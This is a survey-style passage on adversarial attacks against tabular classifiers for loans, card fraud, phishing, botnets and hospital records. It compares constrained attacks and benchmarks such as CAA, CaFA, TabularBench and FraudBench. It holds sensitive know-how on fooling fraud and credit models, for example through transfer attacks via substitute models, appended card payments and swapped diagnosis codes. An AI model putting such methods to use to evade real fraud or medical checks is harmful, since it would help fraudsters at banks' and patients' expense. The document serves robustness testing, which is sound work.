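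The gap between CPGD and CAPGD is less certain than it appears in the table. In Simonetto and colleagues' 2023 report, a TabTransformer with the same 93.6% accuracy on the phishing data fell to 21.8% under CPGD, and CPGD beat CAPGD on two of the three phishing models. The step schedule does not explain CPGD's weaker result in 2024, because the 2023 report gives the same schedule and the same number of rounds. With ten rounds, the steps shrink tenfold each time, from ε/10 to ε/100 and so on, so together they cover only about a ninth of the budget if every gradient has length one. CAA, the combined attack, gave nearly the same result in both reports (8.8% and 8.9%), which makes it a more reliable test than either gradient attack.

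Even CAA can overstate a model's robustness if it stops too soon. A network called RLN kept 94.0% accuracy on the traffic data after 100 generations of search, but its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. Two other networks stayed robust on the same data at every search length. A tester can't tell these cases apart without running the longer search, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the tester also reports how long the attack ran.

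CAA has since become a common test. Simonetto and colleagues ran it on more than 200 models for *TabularBench*. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA against networks pretrained for use on many different tables.

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) refines altered loan records with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in stages. The refined records fooled the network as often as CAPGD's and had far smaller violations, measured as a sum of squares. This is useful, but a bank that checks the instalment formula would still reject a record whose instalment is slightly off.

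Silva and colleagues added a rule-enforcing step to several black-box attacks and found that it increased total run time little. Without that step, an attack called HopSkipJump produced values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot fields for a person's state, where no value should exceed 1.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* sets the harder goal of finding a single change δ that fools the model on many records. An attacker who had one could reuse it without a new search for each record. Such a change is hard to find when a record's values must satisfy equations. For example, cutting 200 dollars from a loan lowers the instalment by an amount that depends on the rate and the term, so no fixed pair of changes to the loan and the instalment can be right for every borrower.

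### How many published attacks obey all the rules

The 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed describe 61 attacks in all, and most of the studies enforce only some of the constraints:

| Constraints handled | Studies |
|---|---|
| Structural (types, bounds and valid categories) | 38 |
| Mutability (fields the attacker cannot change) | 33 |
| Relations between fields | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

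Relations probably come last because they take the most work. A tester can clip an age to between 0 and 120 without knowing the field, but has to find out how an instalment depends on a rate. Nineteen studies enforced relations explicitly, with penalties, solvers or some other way of moving a record back to a valid one. Thirteen did so implicitly, mostly by training a generator on real records in the hope that its output would obey the same relations. This often fails, and the review cites a study in which up to 99% of generated records broke the rules.

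People supplied the rules in 14 studies, and software extracted them automatically in 5. Only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code, which limits the choice for testers outside the research groups.

### CaFA and rules mined from data

A bank may have hundreds of fields and nobody who knows all the relations between them. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, extracts the rules from past records in the form of denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that can't all hold at once for a pair of records. On loan data, for example, a program might find this one:

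No two loans have the same rate and the same term if the larger loan has the smaller instalment.

This rule can catch the altered loan of 9,800 dollars that still has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose the past records include a loan of 9,900 dollars with the same rate and term, whose instalment is 328.82. The altered loan is smaller but has the larger instalment, so the pair breaks the rule. If the records include no such loan between 9,800 and 10,000 dollars, the rule misses the error. How closely the mined rule approximates the formula depends on the data.

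CaFA accepts a denial constraint even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, because real databases contain mistakes. It then builds an adversarial example in two stages. The first, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that scales each step to the range of the field, rounds whole-number fields and always leaves exactly one category selected. An optional addition freezes the least useful fields to reduce the attacker's effort. In the second stage, a solver changes the record so that it obeys the mined rules. The solver holds most fields fixed, and CaFA looks for the smallest set of fields that the solver must be allowed to change.

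CaFA succeeds fairly often with a solver, while the 2021 framework failed with one. TabPGD already produces records with few violations, so the solver has less to change and is less likely to undo the attack. In a test on phishing data with another kind of mined rule, about 78% of the altered records were valid and fooled the model before the solver ran, and about 88% afterwards. CaFA also found more valid adversarial examples than CPGD and MOEVA on all three of its datasets, with validity judged by CaFA's own denial constraints. That comparison did not include CAPGD or CAA, so it doesn't settle which current attack is stronger. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) later used CaFA on other classifiers, including kernel machines, an older kind of model.

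Very large rule sets are the main difficulty. To test one record against one denial constraint, CaFA would have to compare it with every record in the training data, and each comparison is a separate rule for the solver. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore rank the constraints and keep only the best, each with a limited number of comparison records. They measured the effect on a dataset of bank customers:

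| Rules kept | Real records that obey all of them | Corrupted records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The middle column shows completeness, measured on customers whose records were not used to mine the rules. The last column shows soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that the rules reject. With 3.5 million rules, CaFA rejects every broken record, but it also rejects 85.6% of real customers. The group chose the set of 5,000 rules.

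### Written rules against mined ones

If a rule is missing, invalid records can count as successful attacks, which makes the model look weaker than it is. A rule that some real records break excludes valid attacks from the search and makes the model look stronger than it is. The set of 5,000 rules has both faults, since it accepts a quarter of the invalid records and rejects more than a tenth of the real ones.

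This makes CaFA's success rates hard to interpret. As Ben-Tov and colleagues improved the rule set for the bank data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 78% to about 30%. Part of that fall is a correction, because the weaker rules had allowed impossible customers. But spurious rules that excluded possible customers may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

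For a bank, spurious rules are more dangerous than invalid records that slip through, because they can keep the search from finding a real attack, and then nobody can review it. A lending officer can still review an invalid record and discard it.

Written rules are safer when they come from arithmetic, like the instalment formula, which holds for every standard loan, including loans unlike any in the training data. But many written rules also come from data. For the Lending Club dataset, Simonetto and colleagues set each field's bounds to its lowest and highest values in the training set, so an applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set would count as invalid.

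The rules used to judge CaFA have a similar weakness. The group created its corrupted bank records by breaking four rules that earlier researchers had derived. One requires every customer with an administrative job to have a secondary education. All the customers in the dataset satisfy it, but an administrator could have a degree. Another requires students to be single and no older than 35, and 0.2% of the customers already break it. Soundness measured this way partly reflects how well a rule set fits the patterns among one bank's customers.

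Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested their attack on 11 real phishing pages from a public archive. They ran the attack on each page's features, then edited the page by hand to match. For one page, they made the web address one character longer with one digit fewer, and hid an email function in code that never runs. The edited page looked the same and fooled the detector. They could successfully change about 55% of the pages, but using the mined rules worked no better than just changing few fields. The rules included the obvious one that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler links between the proportions of different hyperlinks.

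Eleven web pages are too few to rank the methods, but a web developer could have supplied the missing rules. One study in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review combined automatic extraction with manual inspection. A tester could also run the same attack twice, once with only the rules that hold by definition and once with the mined rules added. If the two robust accuracies differ widely, the result depends on the mined rules, and an expert in the field should check them before the bank relies on the higher figure.

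## Do domain constraints protect a classifier by themselves?

Every domain constraint removes some of the records that an attacker could submit, so adding one can never make an attacker stronger. This seems to make a classifier of loans or payments safer than a classifier of photographs, but a research group at Pennsylvania State University tested the idea twice and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both studies used security data, so they apply to banks and hospitals only by analogy.

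### Two studies of security data

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, attacked neural networks that classify network connections as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. Their main dataset, NSL-KDD, has 41 features. They took the domain constraints from the data, allowing a feature to appear with a protocol, such as TCP or UDP, if at least one training record combines the two.

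Their attack changes one feature at a time, picking the one that does most to make the connection look harmless. If the new value doesn't fit the protocol, the attack also switches the protocol and zeroes every feature the new protocol can't have. For example, changing the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which runs only over TCP, turns the whole record into a TCP connection.

More than 95% of the attacks succeeded, about as many as on images. On NSL-KDD they needed to change only about four features on average. The group then froze random sets of features. The success rate began to drop when the attacker could change about 12 of the 41 features, and with five it was still just under 50%. That last test used the 317 records that the network had classified correctly with the most confidence, which were probably harder to disguise than most.

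However, these networks performed poorly even on unaltered connections. In one run, the network classified 2,532 of 6,416 malicious connections as harmless. The group also could not check whether an altered connection would still carry out its attack. As a substitute, they froze randomly chosen features, but a random set may leave out the features that make an attack work.

A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, used a shortened NSL-KDD with 11 features and a phishing dataset with 10. A program listed simple candidate rules and deleted any that a real record contradicted, which left 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for phishing. The group chose the loosest type of rule to give the attacker the best chance.

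In one study, up to 82% of the adversarial examples generated by ordinary PGD, which ignores domain constraints, were invalid. The researchers then used a solver to try to repair the invalid records. On the phishing data, enforcing the constraints this way raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. The researchers concluded that constraints add robustness.

### Why the results differ

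Both studies assumed a white-box attacker, but the 2020 attacker took the rules into account at every step. The 2021 attacker changed many features at once without regard to the rules, then relied on a solver to repair the result. The solver could change at most 20% of the features (two out of ten). On the phishing data, it could not repair about 40% of the PGD examples, and the group counted each failure as a correct classification. Other examples became valid but no longer fooled the model. The gain in accuracy therefore reflects how badly PGD and this repair work together, as well as any protection from the rules.

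The 2021 paper contains evidence for this reading. Sheatsley and colleagues also tried an attack that changes only the most influential feature in each round. After ten rounds, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, and the solver could repair almost all of those. Under the same rules, nearly 60% of PGD's records broke one.

In early trials, the group had instead enforced the rules at every step, and some records became stuck on small "archipelagos" of valid values. This hinders an attack that moves in small steps, but the 2020 attack could jump between these islands because it changed the protocol and cleared the conflicting features in one move.

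The two attackers also had different goals. The 2020 attacker wanted malicious traffic to look harmless, while the 2021 attacker wanted any wrong answer, including a false alarm on harmless traffic. Unlike the 2020 attacker, though, the 2021 attacker had to keep each feature within the range seen for the traffic's original class. For example, if flooding attacks in the data always have high packet rates, an altered flooding attack must have one too. This is a sensible way to preserve the attack's function.

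The results are compatible given these differences. An attack designed for images mostly produces invalid records, which a system could discard, but an attack designed to follow the rules can still succeed.

### Filtering afterwards or enforcing during the attack

If a tester runs an attack that ignores the domain constraints and then discards the invalid results, the remaining successes are real, but the attack may have missed many others. The success rate after filtering is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker who obeys the constraints could achieve, and the rate before filtering is an upper limit if the search is thorough.

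FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, measures this gap on four financial datasets:

- LCLD has 1.34 million loans. Its rules include the instalment formula and the limit on open accounts.
- IEEE-CIS has about 590,000 online payments, of which 3.5% are fraudulent. Each categorical field must have exactly one value, and amounts and counts can't be negative.
- Sparkov has 1.3 million simulated card payments, with rules for categories and ranges.
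- CCFD has about 285,000 card payments whose fields are anonymised, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them. It serves as a control.

The main comparison uses a small neural network and CAPGD, with ten rounds and a budget of 0.1 per field. For a numeric field, this is a tenth of a standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues tested the same trained networks in three ways:

1. They ignored the rules.
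2. They ignored the rules during the attack and filtered out invalid records afterwards.
3. They enforced the main rules after every round, for example by recomputing the instalment. They did this once with every field open to change and once with the immutable fields frozen.

They then counted valid prediction flips, meaning valid altered records that the model classifies differently from the originals. They averaged the counts over three training runs.

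On LCLD, filtering left only 3.7 valid flips. Enforcing the instalment formula during the attack produced 2,071.0 valid flips, and also freezing the immutable fields produced 2,832.3. A bank that relied on filtering would have concluded that its model was almost immune, and the PR-AUC would have supported that conclusion, at 0.306 after filtering and 0.308 with no attack. On CCFD, which has no rules to apply, filtering changed nothing.

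The low count on LCLD is mostly due to CAPGD. Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random, also ignored the rules, but 38.9% of the loans it altered were valid, compared with 0.1% for CAPGD.

The choice of test can also change which model looks best. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC when the test ignored the rules, and XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, had the lowest. Filtering reversed the order. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules enforced, so neither ranking shows which model would better resist an attacker who follows the rules.

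### Does an unconstrained test predict the constrained result?

A bank might hope to avoid writing rules by running a standard attack and assuming that a model which resists it will also resist a constrained one. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared the two kinds of test and found no relation between them for normally trained models. These are the accuracies of five networks on phishing web addresses:

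| Network | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

Under the constrained attack, RLN classifies barely one address in ten correctly, while STG classifies more than five times as many correctly. A buyer who looked only at the third column would still choose RLN.

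An attack that obeys the domain constraints has fewer options but does more damage, because *TabularBench* counts an invalid record as a failed attack. On LCLD, the attack that ignored the constraints produced almost no valid records that fooled the five normally trained networks, so their accuracy did not change. The constrained attack reduced the accuracy of four of the five to below 8%.

The scoring also partly explains why the relation is missing. If an attack almost never succeeds, its results nearly match the models' ordinary accuracy and don't show which model is weak. The finding therefore applies to unconstrained attacks scored after filtering. A relation might still appear if a tester counted every wrong answer, valid or not. Simonetto and colleagues did find a roughly linear relation for three of the five architectures after adversarial training with added synthetic data.

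### Botnet traffic and longer searches

Enforcing the rules during the attack doesn't show whether they protect the classifier either, because the search can still miss adversarial examples that exist. The clearest case is a classifier that detects botnets, networks of hijacked computers, in the CTU-13 traffic data. An attacker can change 432 of the data's 756 features, subject to 360 relations. One rule stops the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and another limits packets to 1,500 bytes.

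CAPGD was not the only gradient attack to fail on this data. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tried two others with no more success, and increasing CAPGD's rounds from 5 to 100 made no difference. A tester with only these tools would probably have credited the 360 relations with making the models safe. The accuracies under CAA's genetic search show how three of the five networks gave way as it ran longer:

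| Network | Gradient attacks | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Search time limited the attack on RLN. With 100 generations of search, the model's accuracy stayed at 94.0% even when the permitted change was ten times as large.

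All five networks had the same rules and the same frozen features, so the rules can't explain why the attack broke three networks but not TabTransformer and STG. Those two may depend on features that the attacker can't change, or an even longer search might break them too. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The rules do increase the computation an attack needs, since 1,000 generations take about 100,000 model evaluations per record. An outsider would have to run such a search on a substitute model, and the protection would then depend on whether the altered record also fooled the real model.

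### Can the attacker change what the model relies on?

A simple model shows when constraints do protect. Suppose a bank's risk score is a weighted sum of fields, with weights wᵢ, and an attacker can move each mutable feature by up to ε. If no relations link the fields, the largest reduction in the score is

ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the mutable features)

Suppose a lender's model computes a score of 0.5 × loan amount + 0.1 × a credit bureau field, where both fields are rescaled and an attacker can change each by at most ε = 0.1. An attacker who could change both fields could lower the score by 0.06. Freezing the bureau field still leaves a possible reduction of 0.05. If the weights were swapped, freezing that field would leave only 0.01. An applicant whose score is 0.04 above the limit could therefore get the loan by changing the loan amount under the first model, but not under the second.

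Relations between features can reduce the effect further. If cutting the loan amount lowers the score by 0.05 but the resulting smaller instalment raises it by 0.03, the applicant lowers the score by only 0.02 overall. This example treats the score as a weighted sum of the features. For small changes to a neural network's inputs, the gradient takes the place of the weights.

FraudBench shows both situations. Zeng and colleagues report the number of valid flips and the share of all flips that were valid, and dividing one by the other gives the approximate total:

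| Dataset and test | All flips | Share valid | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, rules enforced | about 2,830 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| LCLD, immutable fields also frozen | about 2,830 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, rules enforced | about 200 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS, immutable fields also frozen | about 4 | 100% | 4.3 |

Freezing fields prevents the attack from breaking rules that involve them, which raises the share of valid records, but it also removes some of the attacker's ways to change the score. On LCLD, the total number of flips stayed the same, and the number of valid flips rose because none of the altered records were invalid any more. The model evidently responds strongly enough to fields a borrower controls, such as the loan amount, income and purpose, for the attack to work without the frozen fields.

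On IEEE-CIS, the category rules alone gave the model little protection. With those rules enforced, the attack cut PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.079. With the immutable fields frozen too, PR-AUC fell only to 0.412. Freezing those fields removed about 98% of the flips. Zeng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information is in fields the payer can't change, such as the payment platform's own risk features.

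A small benefit from freezing fields may not show up on LCLD, because the attack was already about as damaging as it could be. PR-AUC was 0.105 with and without frozen fields. When 20% of loans are positives, the lowest possible score is about 0.11, and the two figures are effectively equal because the share of positives is rounded. At that score, nearly every bad loan ranks below nearly every good one. Freezing fields might have made a difference with a smaller attack budget.

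The flip counts also include changes that an attacker wouldn't want. FraudBench records a flip whenever the model's answer on the altered record differs from its answer on the original, so it counts approved loans that become rejected as well as rejected loans that become approved. Since borrowers repaid 80% of the loans in LCLD, changes from approval to rejection could make up much of the total. The 2,832.3 flips therefore don't mean that 2,832 bad loans were approved, and the 4.3 flips on IEEE-CIS might not include any missed fraud. All three ways of testing count flips the same way, so the contrast between filtering and enforcing still holds for wrong answers in general. To estimate a lender's losses, a tester would have to count only the flips that an attacker wants.

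The budget can also keep a test from covering valid changes of category. Under one-hot encoding, a budget of 0.1 lets the chosen category's value fall only from 1 to 0.9 and another category's value rise only from 0 to 0.1. The program then restores a single category by picking the largest value, which is always the original one. Enforcing the category rules in this test therefore amounts to freezing the categories. On Sparkov, this raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.005 to 0.440, but the test didn't include a fraudster who makes a valid purchase in a different category.

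The protection on IEEE-CIS likewise depends on the list of frozen fields, which Zeng and colleagues call conservative. Attackers may differ in which fields they can control. A thief with a stolen card number can't change the customer's account history, but one with access to several hijacked accounts can choose the account whose history looks safest.

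## How easily are undefended credit, fraud and patient-record models fooled?

Freezing some fields protected a model of online payments but did nothing for a model of loans, so testers have to measure each model's vulnerability separately. The widest comparison is *TabularBench*, in which Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network on five datasets. They found only five public datasets that came from real applications and had two classes and known relations between the fields. LCLD covers loans, WiDS covers intensive-care patients, and the other three cover phishing addresses, botnet traffic and malware. Much of the evidence on credit scoring therefore comes from one lender's loans. Zeng and colleagues' survey of AI security in finance lists proprietary data among the obstacles to reproducing results.

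### Five networks on loans and intensive-care patients

The five networks differ in how they treat the fields of a record. TabTransformer applies attention to the categorical fields. TabNet works in several steps and selects which fields to use in each. RLN trains a separate penalty for each weight, which removes most of the connections. STG (stochastic gates) learns which fields to leave out, and VIME is trained to fill in hidden values before it is trained to classify. The attack, CAA, combines gradient steps with genetic search. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and an L2 budget of 0.5.

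Simonetto and colleagues measured accuracy only on the class that an attacker wants to escape (borrowers who failed to repay and patients who died), so their accuracy is the same as recall. On the whole LCLD test set, TabTransformer had a recall of 69.9% and a precision of 31.4%. About 201 of every 1,000 loans go bad, and TabTransformer would flag about 140 of them, along with about 307 good loans. If every bad borrower could run the attack, TabTransformer would flag only about 16 of the 201 bad loans.

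Accuracy on a single class can be misleading, because a model that assigns everyone to that class gets a perfect score. One VIME network, trained on WiDS with synthetic patients added, predicted death for every patient, so it kept 100% accuracy on that class under attack, but its accuracy over both classes was 9%.

The networks in this table had ordinary training, with no synthetic data:

| Network | LCLD, no attack | LCLD, attacked | WiDS, no attack | WiDS, attacked |
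|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 75.5% | 45.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 72.3% | 50.3% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 79.7% | 5.3% |

(The main table of *TabularBench* prints 50.3% for STG on WiDS, the same figure as for VIME, but the detailed results in the appendix give 63.8%, as does *Constrained Adaptive Attack*.)

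On LCLD, the five networks score within about three points of one another before the attack, but four of them collapse under it. On WiDS, TabNet is the most accurate network without an attack and by far the least accurate with one. Across all the normally trained networks, including those trained with synthetic data, the correlation between accuracy with and without the attack is 0.15 on LCLD and 0.03 on WiDS. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

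### Why does STG hold up?

STG doesn't seem to look robust merely because its gradients are useless to an attacker. If it did, a method that needs no gradients should break it. On the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues found that their gradient attack left STG with 55.5% accuracy, while two searches that use no gradients left it with 55.4% and 53.0%. Records altered to fool other models didn't work well either. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, STG's accuracy stayed between 59.8% and 65.1% on records altered to fool eight other models.

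A lucky training run is also unlikely to explain STG's robustness. *TabularBench* trained six more STG networks on LCLD, each with a different kind of synthetic loan added. Under attack, each kept at least 61% of its original accuracy, while none of the corresponding TabTransformer, RLN and VIME networks had an accuracy above 10.1%.

The gates may explain the difference. STG multiplies each field by a learned gate, and training penalises the network for each open gate. Changing a field whose gate is closed has no effect on the score. If the open gates belong mostly to the 19 fields that Lending Club controls, a borrower can do little to change the score.

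However, RLN and TabNet also limit which inputs they rely on, and their accuracy under attack fell to almost zero. Ignoring fields protects a model only if an attacker can change those fields, and STG isn't trained to ignore them in particular. It may have done so by chance on LCLD. A tester could check by listing the open gates, then repeating the attack with the 19 frozen fields unfrozen. If STG's accuracy then collapsed like the others', the frozen fields were protecting it; otherwise, the network probably responds weakly to small changes in any field.

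### Models that learn from examples at prediction time

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on a large number of artificial tables. To classify a loan application, a bank gives the model a set of past loans with their outcomes, called the context. The model infers the pattern from these loans without being trained on them, so its parameters don't change.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same attack and budget. The attacker knew the parameters and the context. A context could hold at most 10,000 records, so the researchers sampled from LCLD's 915,000 training loans. They repeated the attack on the five *TabularBench* networks and got similar results. On LCLD, STG scored 52.6% and none of the others exceeded 5.6%.

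On LCLD, TabPFNv2 fell from 59.7% to about 9% (the paper gives both 8.5% and 9.0%), and TabICL fell from 59.6% to 10.2%. On WiDS, both ended at about 31%, lower than every ordinary network except TabNet. Training on thousands of artificial tables evidently gave them no special protection. Giving the models more examples in their context made TabPFNv2 much less robust on LCLD and made little difference elsewhere.

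On phishing addresses, the gradient attack alone left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy, but the full attack reduced this to 20.2%.

Doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the two models' results on LCLD but lowered them further on WiDS. Results on patient records may therefore have fallen less partly because the budget has to cover 186 fields in WiDS and only 28 in LCLD. The smaller falls are weak evidence that patient records are safer.

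### Boosted trees and random forests

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Foe for Fraud* that financial firms have relied heavily on older kinds of model, including decision trees. A decision tree classifies a record through a series of tests, such as whether the loan exceeds 9,900 dollars. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A random forest combines the predictions of trees trained on different random samples. Banks have good reason to keep using trees, since XGBoost separated the two classes slightly better than any of the five networks on both LCLD and WiDS.

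They are no safer, though. These are the results in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*:

| Model | LCLD, no attack | LCLD, attacked | WiDS, no attack | WiDS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 80.4% | 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 49.3% | 11.0% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 70.7% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% |

Under attack, XGBoost was slightly more accurate than four of the five networks on the loan data, but less accurate than four of the five on the patient data. XGBoost was tested with a weaker attack, because only the genetic search can run without a gradient, so its accuracy is more likely to be overestimated than the networks'.

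### Attacks that carry over to other models

The random forest's 27.5% on LCLD overstated its robustness because the search had missed many records that would fool it. When the researchers gave the forest loan records altered to fool VIME, its accuracy fell to 6.5%. The same records cut XGBoost to 10.2%, TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks on each model did.

Models trained on the same data tend to depend on the same fields, so a change that fools one often fools another. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds such a change using a substitute model and then tries it on the target. Foundation models are convenient substitutes because the attacker doesn't have to train or tune them, only supply a few thousand labelled loans as context.

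TabICL is a more convenient substitute model, but attacks built on it can be weaker. Loan records altered to fool TabICL left XGBoost with 36.8% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for records altered to fool VIME. On WiDS, however, TabICL was among the better substitutes for attacking trees, and its records cut XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7% and the random forest's from 49.3% to 27.7%.

These tests gave the attacker the data behind the target model, which few outsiders would have. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* also measured what happens with less. The target was TabPFNv2 on LCLD, which flags 59.6% of bad loans before an attack:

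| Loans in the attacker's substitute | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the target's context | 46.0% |
| Another 10,000 loans from the same training set | 32.6% |
| The target's exact context | 9.2% |

An attacker using similar loans thus did about half as much damage as one using the exact context. The middle result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

### Card payments

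Fok and colleagues tested whether an attack on one card-fraud model also fools another, using the set of anonymised payments that serves as the control in *FraudBench*. They attacked a logistic regression with a single gradient step that changed every field by 2.2, which reduced the model's recall from 0.92 to 0.56. Of the 36 altered frauds that the logistic regression missed, a random forest also missed 34.

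This is less alarming than it looks, because the anonymised fields are mathematical mixtures of the original payment details, and nobody can tell whether a real payment could produce the altered values. A change of 2.2 is also large for many of these fields. In the example Fok and colleagues print, the last mixture goes from −0.15 to −2.35, while the amount falls only from 19.73 to 17.53. They take this as a sign that the attack targets the abstract fields, but every field changed by 2.2, which is small for a payment amount. They also don't report whether random changes of the same size would have fooled the forest.

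The recall of 0.56, by contrast, may understate the model's vulnerability. Larger steps did not lower recall, and Fok and colleagues suggest that the attack had reached its maximum effect. But in a logistic regression, moving twice as far in the same direction lowers the weighted sum by twice as much, so a large enough step should hide every fraud. A likelier explanation is that the computer rounds the model's probability to exactly 1 for the most obvious frauds. The gradient is then zero, and the attack leaves those payments unchanged. If so, a better attack could reduce recall much further.

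Some fraud and credit models read a customer's payments in order, much as a language model reads words. An attacker can't delete past payments but can add new ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov and colleagues (2021) paid special attention to attackers who add payments to the end of the sequence without knowing the model. They found that a couple of added payments could be enough to fool a neural network. Any purchase the card can make produces a valid record. But the added purchases cost money, and a thief who makes them with a stolen card gives the bank more chances to block it.

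### Hospital records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to predict deaths in hospital. Its input was a table for each patient, with one row per measurement and one column per point in time. Their attack searches for the altered record that minimises

max(current score − target score, 0) + λ × (sum of the absolute changes)

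The current score is the network's score for its original answer, and the target score is its score for the answer that the attacker wants. The first term reaches zero when the target score rises to match the current score. The second term penalizes the total change, with weight λ.

The attack by Sun and colleagues penalises the total change, which favours a few larger changes over many small ones. Suppose an attacker could fool the network by changing one value by 0.8 or ten values by 0.15 each. The total change is 0.8 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the attack would make the single change. An L2 penalty would favour the ten small changes, whose L2 distance is 0.47, against 0.8 for the single change. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because altering many entries at once can introduce a new illness, for example by adding both hypertension and heart failure to the record of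 a patient who had neither.

Researchers found that slight changes to medical records could make a well-trained network classify a dying patient as healthy, especially if the patient was already close to the boundary between the two answers. They wanted to help hospital staff by using the attack to find the entries where a wrong measurement would do the most harm, so that nurses could take extra care with them.

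Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, assumed an attacker who sees only the model's risk score. They attacked models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from the diagnosis codes of a patient's past visits. The attack has four steps:

1. Measure how much each visit, and each code within it, adds to the risk score.
2. Choose a code to replace at random, with better odds for the codes that matter more.
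3. Try the other codes in the same category of ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases, and keep the one that changes the score most.
4. Use the size of that change to adjust the odds, and continue until the attack succeeds or reaches the limit on changed codes.

The attack had the highest average success rate of the black-box attacks that Ye and colleagues compared, and on the dementia data it even beat a white-box attack. A clinic chooses the codes itself, so it would find this kind of attack easy to carry out, but it would need to query the model many times.

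Replacing a code with another from the same category looks plausible, but the change can still be medically large. In ICD-9, code 250.00 means diabetes without complications, and 250.40 means diabetes with kidney complications. A model that predicts kidney disease should respond to that swap.

### What is a small change to a laboratory value?

Doctors judge a change in a laboratory value by whether a repeat test might produce it and whether it would alter the treatment, but an L2 distance measures neither. Suppose the potassium values in a dataset run from 2 to 8 millimoles per litre and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1. Lowering a patient's potassium from 6.8 to 4.4 is then a change of 0.4, which fits within an L2 budget of 0.5 even though it replaces a reading that signals a medical emergency, because potassium that high can stop the heart, with a normal one.

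If a network predicts survival after that change, it has judged a false record reasonably, and a doctor who saw only the record might do the same. The attack is therefore closer to forgery than to evasion. The same budget also allows an attacker to change 100 fields by 0.05 each. For potassium, that is 0.3 millimoles per litre, which could be ordinary variation between two blood samples. If many such changes alter the network's prediction, the network itself has a weakness, although 100 results would be very unlikely to all shift in the misleading direction by chance.

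The WiDS figures don't separate the two cases. A hospital could separate them by rerunning the attack with a limit on how much each field can change, based on how much repeat tests usually differ. Any record that still fooled the network would point to a fault in the model, and the hospital would have to worry about measurement errors as well as tampering.

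## How robust are classifiers of medical images and signals?

An altered loan record may fail a check against the instalment formula, but scans have no comparable formula. Scans and heart traces must still meet certain requirements to look real, though few researchers have written these as rules that a program can check. Most use the standard definition, which allows any change smaller than ε, and assume that a small enough change leaves the scan looking real.

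### What takes the place of the rules

Five things limit what an altered scan or trace can look like:

- Standard acquisition: clinics take images from fixed positions at fixed exposures, so a tilted or oddly bright chest X-ray stands out.
- Anatomy: organs have typical shapes and places, and a patient's new scan should resemble the last one.
- Smoothness: a heart trace rises and falls in curves, so a trace full of tiny square steps looks artificial.
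- File format: files store pixels as whole numbers, and saving a file rounds away any smaller change.
- The clinician's eye: a radiologist may notice a strange texture or a scan that doesn't fit the patient's history.

A program can check the file format exactly and measure smoothness. Checking anatomy is much harder, because a program that judges whether a lung looks normal would probably be another neural network, which an attacker could also try to fool.

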